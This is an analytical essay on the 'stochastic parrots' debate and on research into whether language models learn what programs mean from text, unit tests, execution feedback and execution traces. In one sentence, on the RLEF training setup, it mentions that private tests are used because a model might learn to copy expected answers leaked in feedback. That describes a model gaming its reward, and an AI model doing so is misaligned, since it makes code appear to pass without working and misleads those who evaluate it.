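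But Bender has added to the confusion. In the same interview she said that people who use the phrase as an insult take it to mean that a system has no inner life, and that this is both true and what the authors mean by it. The 2021 definition, however, is that a model combines linguistic forms "without any reference to meaning". A system could have no inner life and still generate text that refers to things. On Stone and Stojnić's view, for instance, a chatbot's sentence can be about Robespierre whether or not the chatbot has thoughts.

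*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people use the phrase for at least seven different claims and move between them when one gets into trouble. The post judges five of the claims to be dead or ailing:

- Language models are Markov chains.
- Their competence is brittle pattern-matching.
- They don't go through the right kind of process to count as reasoning.
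- They can't update their beliefs.
- They have no real goals.

It considers the other two impossible to refute. One is that a language model can't be held to account for what it says and so doesn't take part in the social practice of giving reasons. The other is that machines lack some non-physical ingredient, such as a soul.

The post rejects the first claim too quickly. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. A model that picks each token using only a limited stretch of preceding text fits this definition if the whole stretch counts as the state. The claim is therefore true of many models, but it gives very little information about them because it puts no limit on how complicated the calculation from state to probabilities can be. The post rightly rejects the idea that a model just stores how often one token follows another.

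A bigger problem is that grounding isn't on the list. One commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* notices this and points to the catapult and bear examples in the 2020 paper. Most of the seven claims are about reasoning, belief or agency. Someone could accept the post's verdict on all seven and still be undecided about whether a system can learn from text alone what "coconut" refers to.

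### Is the phrase out of date?

Many critics say the phrase may have suited the models of 2021 but does not fit newer ones. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a well-known version of this argument on the television program *60 Minutes* in 2023, saying that a system has to understand a sentence to predict the next word really accurately. He had given GPT-4 a puzzle in which a house has white, blue and yellow rooms, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 answered that the blue rooms needed repainting and that the yellow ones could be left to fade.

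This answer is hard to explain as "haphazardly stitching together" bits of text. But Bender and Koller would ask whether "yellow" and "paint" are connected to anything for GPT-4, and a correct answer in words doesn't show that they are. In his general argument, Hinton also assumes that only understanding would lead to very good predictions, which is the point in dispute. Goldstein and Levinstein's more cautious version of the argument doesn't need this assumption.

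Kempt and Lavie (2026) conclude in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that the parrot metaphor was apt for earlier models but that people should now abandon it. Their argument is based on reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. Such a model can try one approach in writing, find a mistake and start again, so it gets new information from its own text, whereas a parrot learns nothing by listening to itself.

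They give two reasons. The metaphor groups language models with parrots as "not human-like" and so suggests that they must be worse than humans, when they may only be different. It could also lead the public to underestimate these systems, leaving people more exposed to the risks and less interested in regulation. The second reason is serious, and slightly awkward for a paper about the dangers of language models, but it doesn't bear on whether the metaphor is accurate.

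Kempt and Lavie accept most of the claim about meaning. They say that reasoning models lack grounding and common sense and don't "understand" in the demanding philosophical sense, so they call what the models do "simulated reasoning". But they disagree with the inference from "it doesn't understand" to "it can't reason". That inference is common, though the 2021 passage on coherence doesn't depend on it. If Kempt and Lavie are right, a system could solve hard problems step by step without meaning anything by the steps.

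### Researchers who defend it or set it aside

Others think critics and defenders have both been arguing about the wrong thing. In *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, Ray and Guest (2026) object equally to people who use "stochastic parrots" only to counter hype and to people who soften their criticism whenever the models improve. They think the issue is "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost", not whether language models work. They say the phrase, when used with "mechanistic precision", specifies what people give up when they hand cognitive work to a machine.

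This makes the phrase much harder to refute with a new benchmark result, because the phrase no longer implies that the models will fail. But Ray and Guest contrast statistical pattern-matching with the "grounded processes that constitute thinking", so their version still depends on the premise that language models aren't grounded. Better models might cast doubt on that premise if they had acquired some connection to the world.

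Eryk Salvaggio published a line-by-line reading of the 2021 passage in October 2026. In the essay *On Flocks*, he explains why he stopped using the term "stochastic flocks" for systems of agents, in which several copies of a model direct and check each other. He doesn't think the original argument is wrong. But after defending it to a room of AI developers in San Francisco, he realized that many people stop listening as soon as they hear "stochastic parrots". Bender replied on social media that the hostility to the phrase is "not unrelated to misogyny" and questioned whether he should abandon it because of how people react. Salvaggio agreed about the misogyny.

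Both may be right about why people react so strongly, but that isn't evidence for or against the claim itself. Salvaggio has one disagreement with the claim, which he calls a quibble. He tells his audiences that he thinks the text has meaning, because in media studies, and by some definitions elsewhere, "meaning" is what language models refer to. If he means conventional meaning, this is the distinction that divides Stone and Stojnić from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, and it is more than a quibble because it decides whether "generated text has no meaning" is true. It doesn't affect the narrower claim that nobody on the producing side meant anything, which Salvaggio seems to accept. In his close reading, he takes "stochastic parrots" to mean that these systems produce fluent text "with no informed intention" and without accountability.

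### Is it only a description?

Two of the four authors answered their critics on Medium in 2026. In the March post *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*, Mitchell says that the phrase describes language models, not "AI". This agrees with the original definition, whose subject is "an LM". Bender would also object to the term "AI" itself. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender says that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from its first use in the 1950s, when John McCarthy and others needed one name for several different problems they wanted funding to work on.

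Mitchell's distinction answers critics who point to what modern AI products can do with search engines and other tools. But it also makes the phrase harder to apply to chatbots, whose replies come from a language model that is part of a larger system and has usually had other kinds of training. If the phrase applies to the model and not to the system, it is unclear what the phrase implies about a chatbot's reply. If it applies only to models that do nothing but predict text, it doesn't cover most of the machine-generated text that people read today.

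In her May post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender says that the phrase is a description, not an argument or a hypothesis, and refers readers to her 2020 paper with Koller for the argument. She had already called the phrase "just a description" in the 2024 interview, so this wasn't a new position adopted under pressure. It is also a fair answer to anyone who treats the phrase as a theory and then refutes it.

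But the passage in the 2021 paper contains an argument, even if the phrase at the end of it doesn't. After denying that generated text is grounded, the paper gives a reason based on the training data, beginning "It can't have been, because".

Even if "without any reference to meaning" is only a description, it could be false. A mechanic can check a description of a car as having no engine by opening the hood. Here it isn't obvious what to check, because the words could describe either of two things.

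The phrase could describe how developers train a model. If that is all it means, it is true of GPT-3, which only learned to predict text, and no experiment on the finished network could show otherwise. It is less clearly true of models trained in other ways.

Or the words could describe the finished model, meaning that nothing in it relates to what the text means. That is a claim about what the network learned, so evidence such as the work on color words and Othello is relevant. The claim doesn't follow from the description of the training, as Othello-GPT's representation of the board shows.

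The conclusion that coherence is in the eye of the beholder requires a claim about the finished model. A fact about training supports that claim only if a system can't learn meaning from form, which Bender and Koller tried to establish in 2020. Calling the phrase "stochastic parrots" a description therefore doesn't protect it from criticism. It means that critics should direct their objections at the 2020 paper, since the phrase's accuracy depends on the strength of that paper's argument.

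That paper did make predictions. The reader who noticed that grounding was missing from the list of seven claims also points out that Bender and Koller thought no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3 soon proved them wrong by doing simple arithmetic. This doesn't refute their argument about meaning, but they had expected the lack of meaning to produce wrong answers, and in this case it didn't.

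## Can a learner work out what programs do from their text?

Bender and Koller also predicted that a language model trained on all the Java code on GitHub couldn't learn what programs do. An obvious objection is that programmers publish unit tests with their programs. A line such as `assert larger(2, 5) == 5` is only text, but it gives a function, its inputs and the result. Programmers rarely publish tests that fail, so a reader can usually rely on the result without running the code.

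Bender and Koller accepted that unit tests could teach a system something about meaning. But they said the learner would have to be "equipped by its human developer with the ability to identify and interpret unit tests", and that the tests would give it a weak form of grounding. They could therefore say that a system that learned from tests hadn't learned from form alone. This protects their argument but narrows it, because the public code that developers use for training contains tests.

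The condition about the developer is also doubtful. Training a text predictor makes the `5` at the end of the line more probable, as it would any other token in that position, whether or not anybody has told the network what `assert` is for. For `larger`, copying one of the two inputs at random would be right about half the time, while working out the result from the function's definition would always be right. A network could therefore learn to use tests as information about functions simply because this improves its predictions. Experiments are needed to find out whether networks do this.

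Programs are a harder case for Bender and Koller's argument than their coconut example, because people can write down a program's inputs and outputs as text. A system that could give the right output for any program and input would seem to grasp all of a program's meaning as they define it.

### Unit tests as questions

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) study mathematically how much a perfect learner with unlimited time could learn from assertions.

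They first define the value of an expression e in a context κ = ⟨l, r⟩, where l and r are the text to its left and right. This value is called the expression's denotation and is written ⟦e | κ⟧. For example, in a language that has only whole numbers and plus signs, the expression "2+6" in "2+6+4" has nothing to its left and "+4" to its right, and its value is 8. A string that isn't a valid expression in its context, such as "+" alone, has the special value ∅.

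Real unit tests cover only what programmers choose to check. To give the learner the best possible chance, Merrill and colleagues replace them with an assertion oracle, an imaginary device that answers any question about whether two expressions have the same value:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

A learner that fails even with the oracle would also fail with the tests on GitHub, and it might fail with those tests even if it succeeds with the oracle, because programmers may never have checked what it needs to know.

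The learner knows what class of languages it is dealing with, but not which language in the class. It works in two stages. In the first stage, μ, it can question the oracle, and it turns each expression e into a representation μ(e). In the second stage, δ, it gets two representations and a context, and has to decide whether the two expressions have the same value there. It can't ask the oracle anything more. The learner "emulates" the language if its decisions are always right:

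δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) = 1 exactly when ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧

The first stage roughly corresponds to training a language model, and the second to using what the model has learned. The learner only has to know which expressions have the same value, not what that value is.

### Finding a match for "2+2"

A language is strongly transparent if each expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. The language of whole numbers and plus signs is strongly transparent, because "2+6" is 8 everywhere. Python isn't, because the value of `x + 6` depends on the value an earlier line gave `x`.

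Merrill and colleagues prove that a learner with the oracle can emulate any strongly transparent language (their Theorem 1). To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and uses the oracle to check whether each one has the same value as the expression. It stops at the first match and uses that string's position in the order as the expression's representation.

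Suppose the symbols are the ten digits in order, followed by the plus sign. The empty string has position 0, "0" has position 1, "1" has position 2, and so on. For "2+2", the oracle answers no to the empty string, "0", "1", "2" and "3", and yes to "4", which has position 5, so the representation of "2+2" is 5. The searches for "1+3" and "4" also end at position 5, while the search for "2+3" ends at position 6. In the second stage, the learner just checks whether two position numbers are the same.

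The search always ends, because it eventually reaches the expression itself. It stops at the same string for two expressions exactly when they have the same value, because the search order never changes and a string can't have two values. The learner asks only about expressions on their own, but in a strongly transparent language, expressions that are equal on their own are equal wherever both are valid.

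Nobody could use this method in practice, because finding a match for the ten-digit number 9999999999 would take about 26 billion questions. The proof shows only that the answers contain enough information. The learner also ends up with nothing resembling a quantity, because its 5 is only a label for all the expressions that equal four.

### A number that no test reveals

Without strong transparency, emulation can be impossible even with the oracle. To prove this, Merrill and colleagues built a class of languages from programs like this one:

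```python
def leq():
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

Each program has a specific number, such as 7, in place of `n`. `M` is a fixed number that the text never gives. Each possible value of `M` defines a different language, including one where `M` is infinite. The learner has to work out which values of `n` make `leq()` equal to `True`.

Suppose `M` is infinite, and the learner asks about the programs in which `n` is 10, 500 and 1,000,000. The oracle answers yes each time, as it would if `M` were 1,000,001. The learner therefore finishes the first stage with the same representations in both cases, and has to make the same decision about the program in which `n` is 1,000,001. In that program, `leq()` is true if `M` is infinite and false if `M` is 1,000,001, so the learner is wrong in one of the two languages. More questions don't help, because after any finite number of them, `M` could still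 be one more than the largest `n` the learner has asked about.

This is difficult because there is no upper limit on `M`. If the learner knew that `M` was at most a million, it could find `M` in about 20 questions by repeatedly asking about a number near the middle of the remaining range.

Merrill and colleagues conclude that assertions don't necessarily provide enough information for emulation, and they see this as support for Bender and Koller. But a programmer who could run these programs without being able to look up `M` would have the same problem, because each run shows only whether one number is below `M`. The theorem is about learning from a finite number of examples, and it doesn't show that reading tests is worse than running code. In ordinary Python, the value of `M` would also normally be in the text, and a program that used `M` without defining it would stop with an error.

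### What the theorems leave open

The definition of emulation allows no mistakes, so the second theorem doesn't rule out approximate learning. A learner that assumed `M` was infinite after a million yes answers would be wrong only when `n` was at least as large as `M`, which might be very rare. The theorem also concerns a class of languages that Merrill and colleagues designed to be impossible to emulate, and it doesn't estimate how hard it is to learn what typical programs do.

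For natural language, they offer only an analogy. In their English version of the programs, one text says that there is a number and that some particular number is less than it. They expect English to be, if anything, harder to learn than code, but say they haven't proved anything about it. In their framework, the value of an expression depends only on the surrounding text, whereas in English, what "the dog" refers to can depend on which dog is in the room.

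### Logic and variables in small networks

*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (Wu, Merrill and colleagues, 2022) tested whether real networks can learn a transparent language from text. The researchers invented a language of logical formulas made from T (true), F (false), "and", "or" and "not". They trained a GPT-2-style network with 87 million parameters on lines such as "(T and F) = (F or F)", in which both sides have the same truth value. Neither side was ever just T or F, so no line directly gave the value of a formula.

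To test whether the network could evaluate new formulas, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to T and F in endings such as "= (T and __)". It gave the right letter the higher probability 97.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then made the language non-transparent by letting "not" reverse the meaning of T and F elsewhere in the formula. The average fell only to 91.1%, although the results varied much more from one ending to another. The accuracy of a probe for whether two formulas were equal fell further, from 98.8% to 79.9%. Losing transparency made learning harder, as expected from the theory, but did not prevent it. A BERT-type network did much worse and was at chance on the changed language.

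The choice of training text also mattered. With only lines of the form a = b, the probe did no better than chance. It reached 92.7% when the researchers added lines of the form a = a, and 98.8% when they also added each line in reverse. The researchers did not build an understanding of "=" into the network, but they had to arrange the text so that the network could learn it. This requirement is a weaker version of Bender and Koller's condition, and ordinary code might not meet it.

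Even the successful network can't have learned that T means true, because every line in the training text would still be correct if T meant false, F meant true, and "and" and "or" swapped meanings. This is the problem of the mirror-image world again. It matters if the formulas are supposed to state truths, but not if they are programs that print a letter, because then a system that gives the right letter has everything right.

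Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-2 and BERT on English. Someone who speaks Lao speaks the official language of Laos, but someone who wants to meet Yuri Gagarin may not want to meet the first person in space if they don't know he was the first. Probes for this difference scored 50.4% and 51.0%, close to chance, on sentences that contained both kinds of phrase. Both models are much smaller than current ones, so the result is weak evidence about newer models.

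Variables are the most common reason why code isn't transparent. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) examined how a network learns to follow them. Each program had 16 assignments, such as `k = 2`, `j = k` and `w = j`, and a final line naming the variable whose value the network had to give. To find that value, the network had to trace up to four steps and ignore irrelevant assignments. At first it guessed digits and was right about 12% of the time. It then learned to pick numbers from the first two lines and reached 56%. Finally it learned to follow the chain, and it got more than 99.9% of new programs right.

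The researchers checked this by replacing parts of the network's internal activity with activity from a program that started from a different number. When they did this at the right points along the chain, the network output the new number. It had therefore learned a procedure that works for new programs, although it still used its shortcut for some programs where the answer was on the first line. Training supplied the correct answer for each program, much as a unit test would. So a network can learn this non-transparent language almost perfectly from examples of results, at least when the programs are this simple.

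### Models that could write programs but not follow them

Learning to read large programs in a real language is a different problem. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) tested Google models with up to 137 billion parameters. Their training text came from web documents, dialogues and Wikipedia. It included tutorials and question-and-answer sites with code, but the developers hadn't specifically added source files. Pages that contained both code and ordinary text made up less than 1% of the tokens.

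The test used short programming problems by crowdworkers, who wrote a description and three assertions for each one. The largest model solved 59.6% of the problems, which means that at least one of its 80 attempts passed all three tests. The researchers then gave it correct programs for such problems and asked for the output on a test input. Here are the results with different information in the prompt:

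| Information in the prompt | Correct outputs |
| --- | --- |
| Program only | 16.4% |
| Description only | 17.6% |
| Two other input-output examples only | 27.2% |
| Program and two examples | 28.8% |

Giving the model the program helped it predict outputs less than giving it two examples did, even though the program determines the output exactly. Adding the program to the examples made little difference. The model's predictions seem to have been based on the pattern in the examples, with little use of the code. After extra training on predicting outputs, the model still scored only 20.8% when given the program alone. Austin and colleagues judged this performance to be far from understanding.

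Comparing 59.6% with 16.4% exaggerates the gap, because the model had 80 attempts at writing each program and only one at predicting each output. But the low score still shows that a model can generate a working program without being able to work out what such a program does. This supports the view that passing a test is poor evidence that a model understands the code it wrote.

### A robot on a grid

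A model might internally represent some of what a program does even if it can't report it. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) looked for such representations in a model they trained from scratch. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a program moves a robot around a grid. Their version had no loops or conditions, only five instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

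The training text contained 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions. Each program came after five grids showing the robot's world at the start and five showing it at the end, all written as tokens. The 350-million-parameter model learned only to predict the next token. Given five new pairs of grids, it then had to generate a program that turned each starting grid into the matching final one. It succeeded 92.4% of the time.

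The training text never showed the grid between two instructions. To find out whether the model represented these intermediate states anyway, Jin and Rinard recorded its internal activity as it generated programs. They trained probes to predict the robot's position, the direction it faced and whether there was an obstacle in front of it. The best probe averaged 82.3% across these properties.

But perhaps the model kept only a list of the instructions so far, and the probe learned to work out the robot's position from the list. To test this, the researchers left the programs and the model's activity unchanged and changed what the instructions meant. In one version, "turn left" meant turn right and vice versa. In another, all five instructions had new meanings, so that "turn right", for example, meant move forward. They recalculated where the robot would be and trained new probes to predict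 that. If the model kept only a list, the new probes should have done as well as the original ones. These are the results for the robot's current state:

| Probe | Actual meanings | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simplest | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| More complex | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Most complex | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did best with the actual meanings, so the model seems to have represented something about what the instructions do, as Jin and Rinard conclude, but how much is less clear. Swapping left and right is the fairer comparison, because the swapped rules mirror the actual ones and should be about equally hard to apply, whereas the other set may be harder. With the swap, the most complex probe lost only 1.7 percentage points. That probe could evidently work out a lot from the model's activity under either set of rules,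 so the figure of 82.3% overstates what the experiment shows about the model. The simplest probe, which can work out less by itself, lost 5.9 points.

The probes' accuracy also rose with the model's ability to generate correct programs. In the third quarter of training, the programs became more varied, but the share of correct ones rose only from about 10% to 25%. In the last quarter, the variety stayed much the same and the share of correct programs rose to over 90%. Across the second half of training, the accuracy of the simplest probe accounted for about 90% of the variation in the share of correct programs (R² = 0.904). This is consistent with the model relying on its representation of the robot's state to generate correct programs, but many things improve during training, so any two of them will tend to rise together. When researchers altered the Othello network's representation of the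 board, its moves changed. Jin and Rinard changed the meanings that the probes had to predict but not the model's representation, so they have less evidence that the model used it.

They also trained probes to predict the robot's state after instructions the model hadn't generated yet, and they suggest that the model encodes what it "intends" to say. The evidence for this is thin. The best probe scored 77.3% for two instructions ahead, but someone who knew the robot's current state and assumed it would stay the same would have scored 75.6%. For one instruction ahead, that assumption would have scored 83.9%, compared with 79.2% for the probe. Even clear evidence of planning would not show communicative intent.

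Jin and Rinard's experiment doesn't refute Bender and Koller's claim about code without any record of what happened when it ran, because the pairs of grids are such a record. Bender and Koller had already accepted that this kind of text could help, but they had also said that a developer must give the learner the ability to interpret tests. The experiment counts against that condition, because Jin and Rinard used a standard network that learned only to predict tokens, and nobody told it that the grids were inputs and outputs. But they did put five examples before each program, in a fixed format, and made sure that every program was correct. Code on GitHub is much less tidy, so the experiment leaves open how much a model can learn from the tests that programmers happen to publish.

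### What if "+" means minus?

Newer models predict outputs much better than the ones from 2021. But a model could score well by knowing how programs usually turn out, since most programs that look like a sorting function do sort. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore changed what the symbols mean. The test programs were in a small language similar to C, with random strings in place of meaningful variable names. Each prompt gave the complete rules of the language, and the model had to predict the final values of the variables. One version of the rules swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" meant subtraction and "<" meant greater than. Another replaced the familiar symbols with rare ones from the Caucasian Albanian script.

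The table shows the results for 162 short programs adapted from human-written code:

| Model | Usual meanings | Rare symbols | Swapped meanings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 84% | 41% |
| DeepSeek's Llama 70B | 88% | 58% | 2% |

Most models had more trouble with swapped meanings than with unfamiliar symbols, so they relied heavily on what "+" usually does and often couldn't apply a new definition. The results also depended on how the researchers wrote the rules. With swapped meanings, QwQ scored 71% under one style of rules and 7% under another that breaks each calculation into smaller steps. On long, randomly generated programs, even Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 69% with the usual meanings to 26% with swapped ones.

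Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that models often rely on learned associations instead of applying the rules in the prompt. This fairly describes most of the models, but they may still know what "+" normally does. An English speaker who has to use "yes" for "no" all afternoon will make mistakes because they know the usual meaning so well. Gemini also scored 97% on short programs, so at least one model could apply new meanings consistently, as some models did with invented languages in the study by Zimmerman and colleagues.

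The difficulty of tracking many values through a long answer can't fully explain why the models fail. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) gave models a simpler task in the same language, which was to predict whether a program would run or stop with an error and, if it stopped, which rule it broke. In one example, a line inside a loop sets a variable to zero and the next line divides by it. The open models they tested still did especially poorly with changed symbols, and got worse as programs became more complex.

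### Predicting outputs in 2026

The most detailed recent results come from Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*. They collected 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contests. Each program had one input that produced a short run and another that produced a longer one. In one case, the program went through a loop five times on the first input and 1,002 times on the second. The models had to predict the final output for both inputs without running any code. For the longer run, they also had to give the values of certain variables partway through a loop and just after it.

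| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The best score for short runs is far above the 2021 score of 16.4%, even though many of these programs are much harder. Turning reasoning on raised scores greatly, which suggests that the models can usually work out what individual lines do but can't combine the effects of many lines without writing down the steps.

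Longer runs remained harder. In 2,397 comparisons of two inputs to the same Python program, models were right on only the shorter input 528 times and on only the longer input 147 times. Chen and colleagues caution that the inputs also differed in other ways, such as the size of the numbers. On 30 cases that used a routine from a Python library for analyzing networks, the best model answered 6 of 120 questions correctly, and the others answered none correctly. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) similarly found that ten models did substantially worse on more complex programs.

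A model that makes mistakes on long program runs may still have the right idea of what the program does. People who know what multiplication is also make mistakes when they multiply two ten-digit numbers by hand. But this comparison holds only if the model usually gets the individual steps right, and we can't tell that from the final answer alone.

It is also hard to tell how much of this ability came from text. Developers now train models on tasks with checkable answers, and this training can include running the code that a model generates. A high score in 2026 therefore shows what a model can work out from a program's text, but not that it learned to do so from text alone.

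Older models provide a cleaner comparison. CRUXEval is a set of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, and one of its tasks is predicting a function's output. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) reports scores on 200 of these functions for several models with about 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 got 17.5% right. CodeLlama, which is Llama 2 trained further on a large amount of code, got 36.5%, so the extra training apparently doubled the score. DeepSeek-Coder, another model trained mainly on code, got 45.5%. *Debugging code world models* (2026) reports 85.0% on the full set for a larger Meta model that was also trained on line-by-line records of running programs.

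*Codoku* (2026) reports that an agent based on the model GLM 5.2 solved all 1,600 CRUXEval tasks, which include finding an input that makes a function return a particular output. But an agent can run the functions, so its score is no evidence of what it could work out by reading them.

The improvement from Llama 2 to CodeLlama is evidence that a model can learn something about what programs do from their text. It doesn't show that code without stated results would have been enough, because public code comes with tests, comments and worked examples that often state what a function returns. Bender and Koller could attribute the whole improvement to these. To test that, someone would have to train two models on the same code, with every stated result removed from one model's copy, and compare how well they predict programs' outputs.

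## Does running code against tests give it a meaning that no reader supplies?

People who read a program can overlook a mistake that becomes obvious when the program runs. Austin and colleagues noted that their models often generated Python code that used a module, such as the text-search module `re`, without importing it. A human reader who knows what the code is supposed to do may not notice the missing line, but Python stops with an error. By contrast, a charitable reader could explain away the conflicting claims in GPT-3's answer about the Wagner group.

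### The counterargument from execution

This difference is the basis of a counterargument to the parrots paper. No single work sets out all of it, but several contribute parts, and together they give something like this:

1. The rules of a programming language, and the machine that applies them, determine what a program does.
2. They therefore also determine whether the program passes a given test, whatever anyone reads into its text.
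3. What a program does is its meaning, at least as Bender and Koller define meaning for Java.
4. So a generated program has a meaning that doesn't come from its readers.
5. If developers train a model on the results of running code, the model learns from more than form.

In discussing Bender and Koller's criticism of language models, Austin and colleagues point out that, unlike in natural language, one can define the semantics of a program precisely by specifying the result of running it. According to The Decoder's *language models defy stochastic parrot narrative display semantic learning*, Jin and Rinard likewise used programs in their robot experiment to have a clear definition of meaning.

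Bender and Koller allowed that unit tests provide a weak form of grounding. As segyges points out, developers now train models on the results of running code and unit tests, among other signals. segyges concludes that Bender and Koller's own argument, taken literally, implies that current models trained this way have access to meaning.

Steps 1 to 4 are about the generated program, and step 5 is about the model. Steps 1 to 4 would apply even to a program that nobody and nothing had tried to produce. If waves left marks on a beach that spelled out the function `larger`, and someone typed them into a computer, the function would still return 5 for the numbers 2 and 5. These steps are a good objection to the claim that coherence is always in the eye of the beholder, but they don't show anything about what produced the text. Learning about the model requires looking at how it was trained and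 what it can do.

### From comparing text to running it

Researchers used to score generated code mainly by comparing it with a correct solution. A common measure was BLEU, which counts the short sequences of words that two texts share. BLEU works badly for `larger` because the faulty version with `<` looks almost the same as the original, while the correct version with `max` looks quite different.

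In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) argued that researchers should judge generated code by running it, as some had already begun to do for translation between programming languages. They released HumanEval, 164 short Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, the source of their training text, already contained solutions to many existing problems.

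They also used BLEU to compare programs generated by their model, Codex, with the reference solutions, to check whether the scores would have led to the same verdicts. On the four randomly chosen problems they plotted, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher. Austin and colleagues likewise found little correlation between BLEU scores and the share of programs that worked. *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (2024) reports that existing measures still correlated only weakly with correctness on HumanEval.

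Running code also showed that models could write valid syntax without writing programs that worked. Veres (2022), in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, cites an evaluation in which only about 3% of one model's solutions to introductory problems failed because of a syntax error, but the best model passed all the tests on only 3.9% of those problems. Veres concluded that such models captured much of the form of code but little or none of its semantics. That was a fair reading of the results at the time, but it doesn't fit the newer models that predict outputs well.

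Results on HumanEval show how much running the programs contributes. A version of Codex with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7% of the problems with a single attempt. When it generated 100 programs per problem and the researchers picked the one the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. For 77.5% of the problems, at least one of the 100 programs passed. So for many problems the model had generated a correct program, but choosing by probability missed it, and somebody had to run the programs to find it.

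The researchers estimated such figures with a formula. If c out of n generated programs are correct, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one correct program is

1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

If 20 of 200 generated programs are correct, the chance of getting at least one correct program is 10% with one attempt and about 66% with ten. A high score with many attempts therefore depends as much on using tests to filter programs as on the model.

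Codex never learned from these tests. It was trained on 159 gigabytes of Python files, and the researchers ran its programs against the tests only afterwards. HumanEval supports the claim that a program can be right or wrong independently of its readers, but it can't support the claim in step 5, which requires the test results to be fed back to the model.

### Training on what happened

One way to do this is to let a model generate programs, run them and reward the ones that work. Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, did this with Meta's Llama models and about 12,700 problems from programming contests. For each problem, the procedure was as follows:

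1. The model receives a description of the problem and generates a program.
2. Software runs the program on a few public tests. If it fails any, the software adds the errors to the conversation, and the model generates another program. It gets up to three attempts.
3. The software runs the final program on private tests, which the model never sees. The reward is 1 if the program passes everything and −1 if it fails anything. A response without valid code gets −0.2.
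4. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make responses that lead to higher rewards more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The private tests are included because the feedback can reveal the expected answers to the public tests, and a model might learn to copy those answers.

The researchers tested the models on 165 new contest problems. In one condition, a model made three separate attempts without feedback, and in the other it received the errors after each failed attempt. These are the shares of problems solved:

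| Model | Separate attempts | With feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after | 30.3% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 25.3% | 24.3% |

Before the training, error messages barely helped the models, and GPT-4o did slightly better without them. Afterwards, they raised the larger Llama model's score by 9.8 percentage points. To check that the content of the messages mattered, Gehring and colleagues replaced them with errors from a faulty program for an unrelated problem. The models then got much worse at repairing their programs. So what a trained model generates next depends on what the computer did with its last program.

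Another way is to show a model what happens inside a program while it runs. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team did this with Code World Model, a model with 32 billion parameters, which they describe in *CWM* (2025). They ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the values of the variables after each line. Such a record is called an execution trace. This function does the same as one of their examples:

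```python
def grow(start, rounds):
    total = start
    for n in range(rounds):
        total = total + total * n
    return total
```

For `grow(1, 3)`, `total` starts at 1. The loop runs with `n` equal to 0, 1 and 2, which makes `total` 1, then 2, then 6, and the function returns 6. The model learned to predict each of these steps from the code and the preceding steps.

To measure the effect, the team trained four smaller models on different mixtures of data. They tested the models on the two CRUXEval tasks, predicting outputs and finding inputs, and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems to fix in existing software.

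| Added training data | Outputs | Inputs | Software problems fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Records of programmers' changes | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| The same, plus execution traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| The same, plus sessions of agents working on software | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

The traces raised the score for predicting outputs by 29 points, which more text about code hadn't done. Bender and Koller could cite this result in their favor, since they had said a model of Java would lack a record of inputs and outputs. But if they accept that the traces supply what was missing, they also have to accept that a model trained on traces has learned something about what programs mean.

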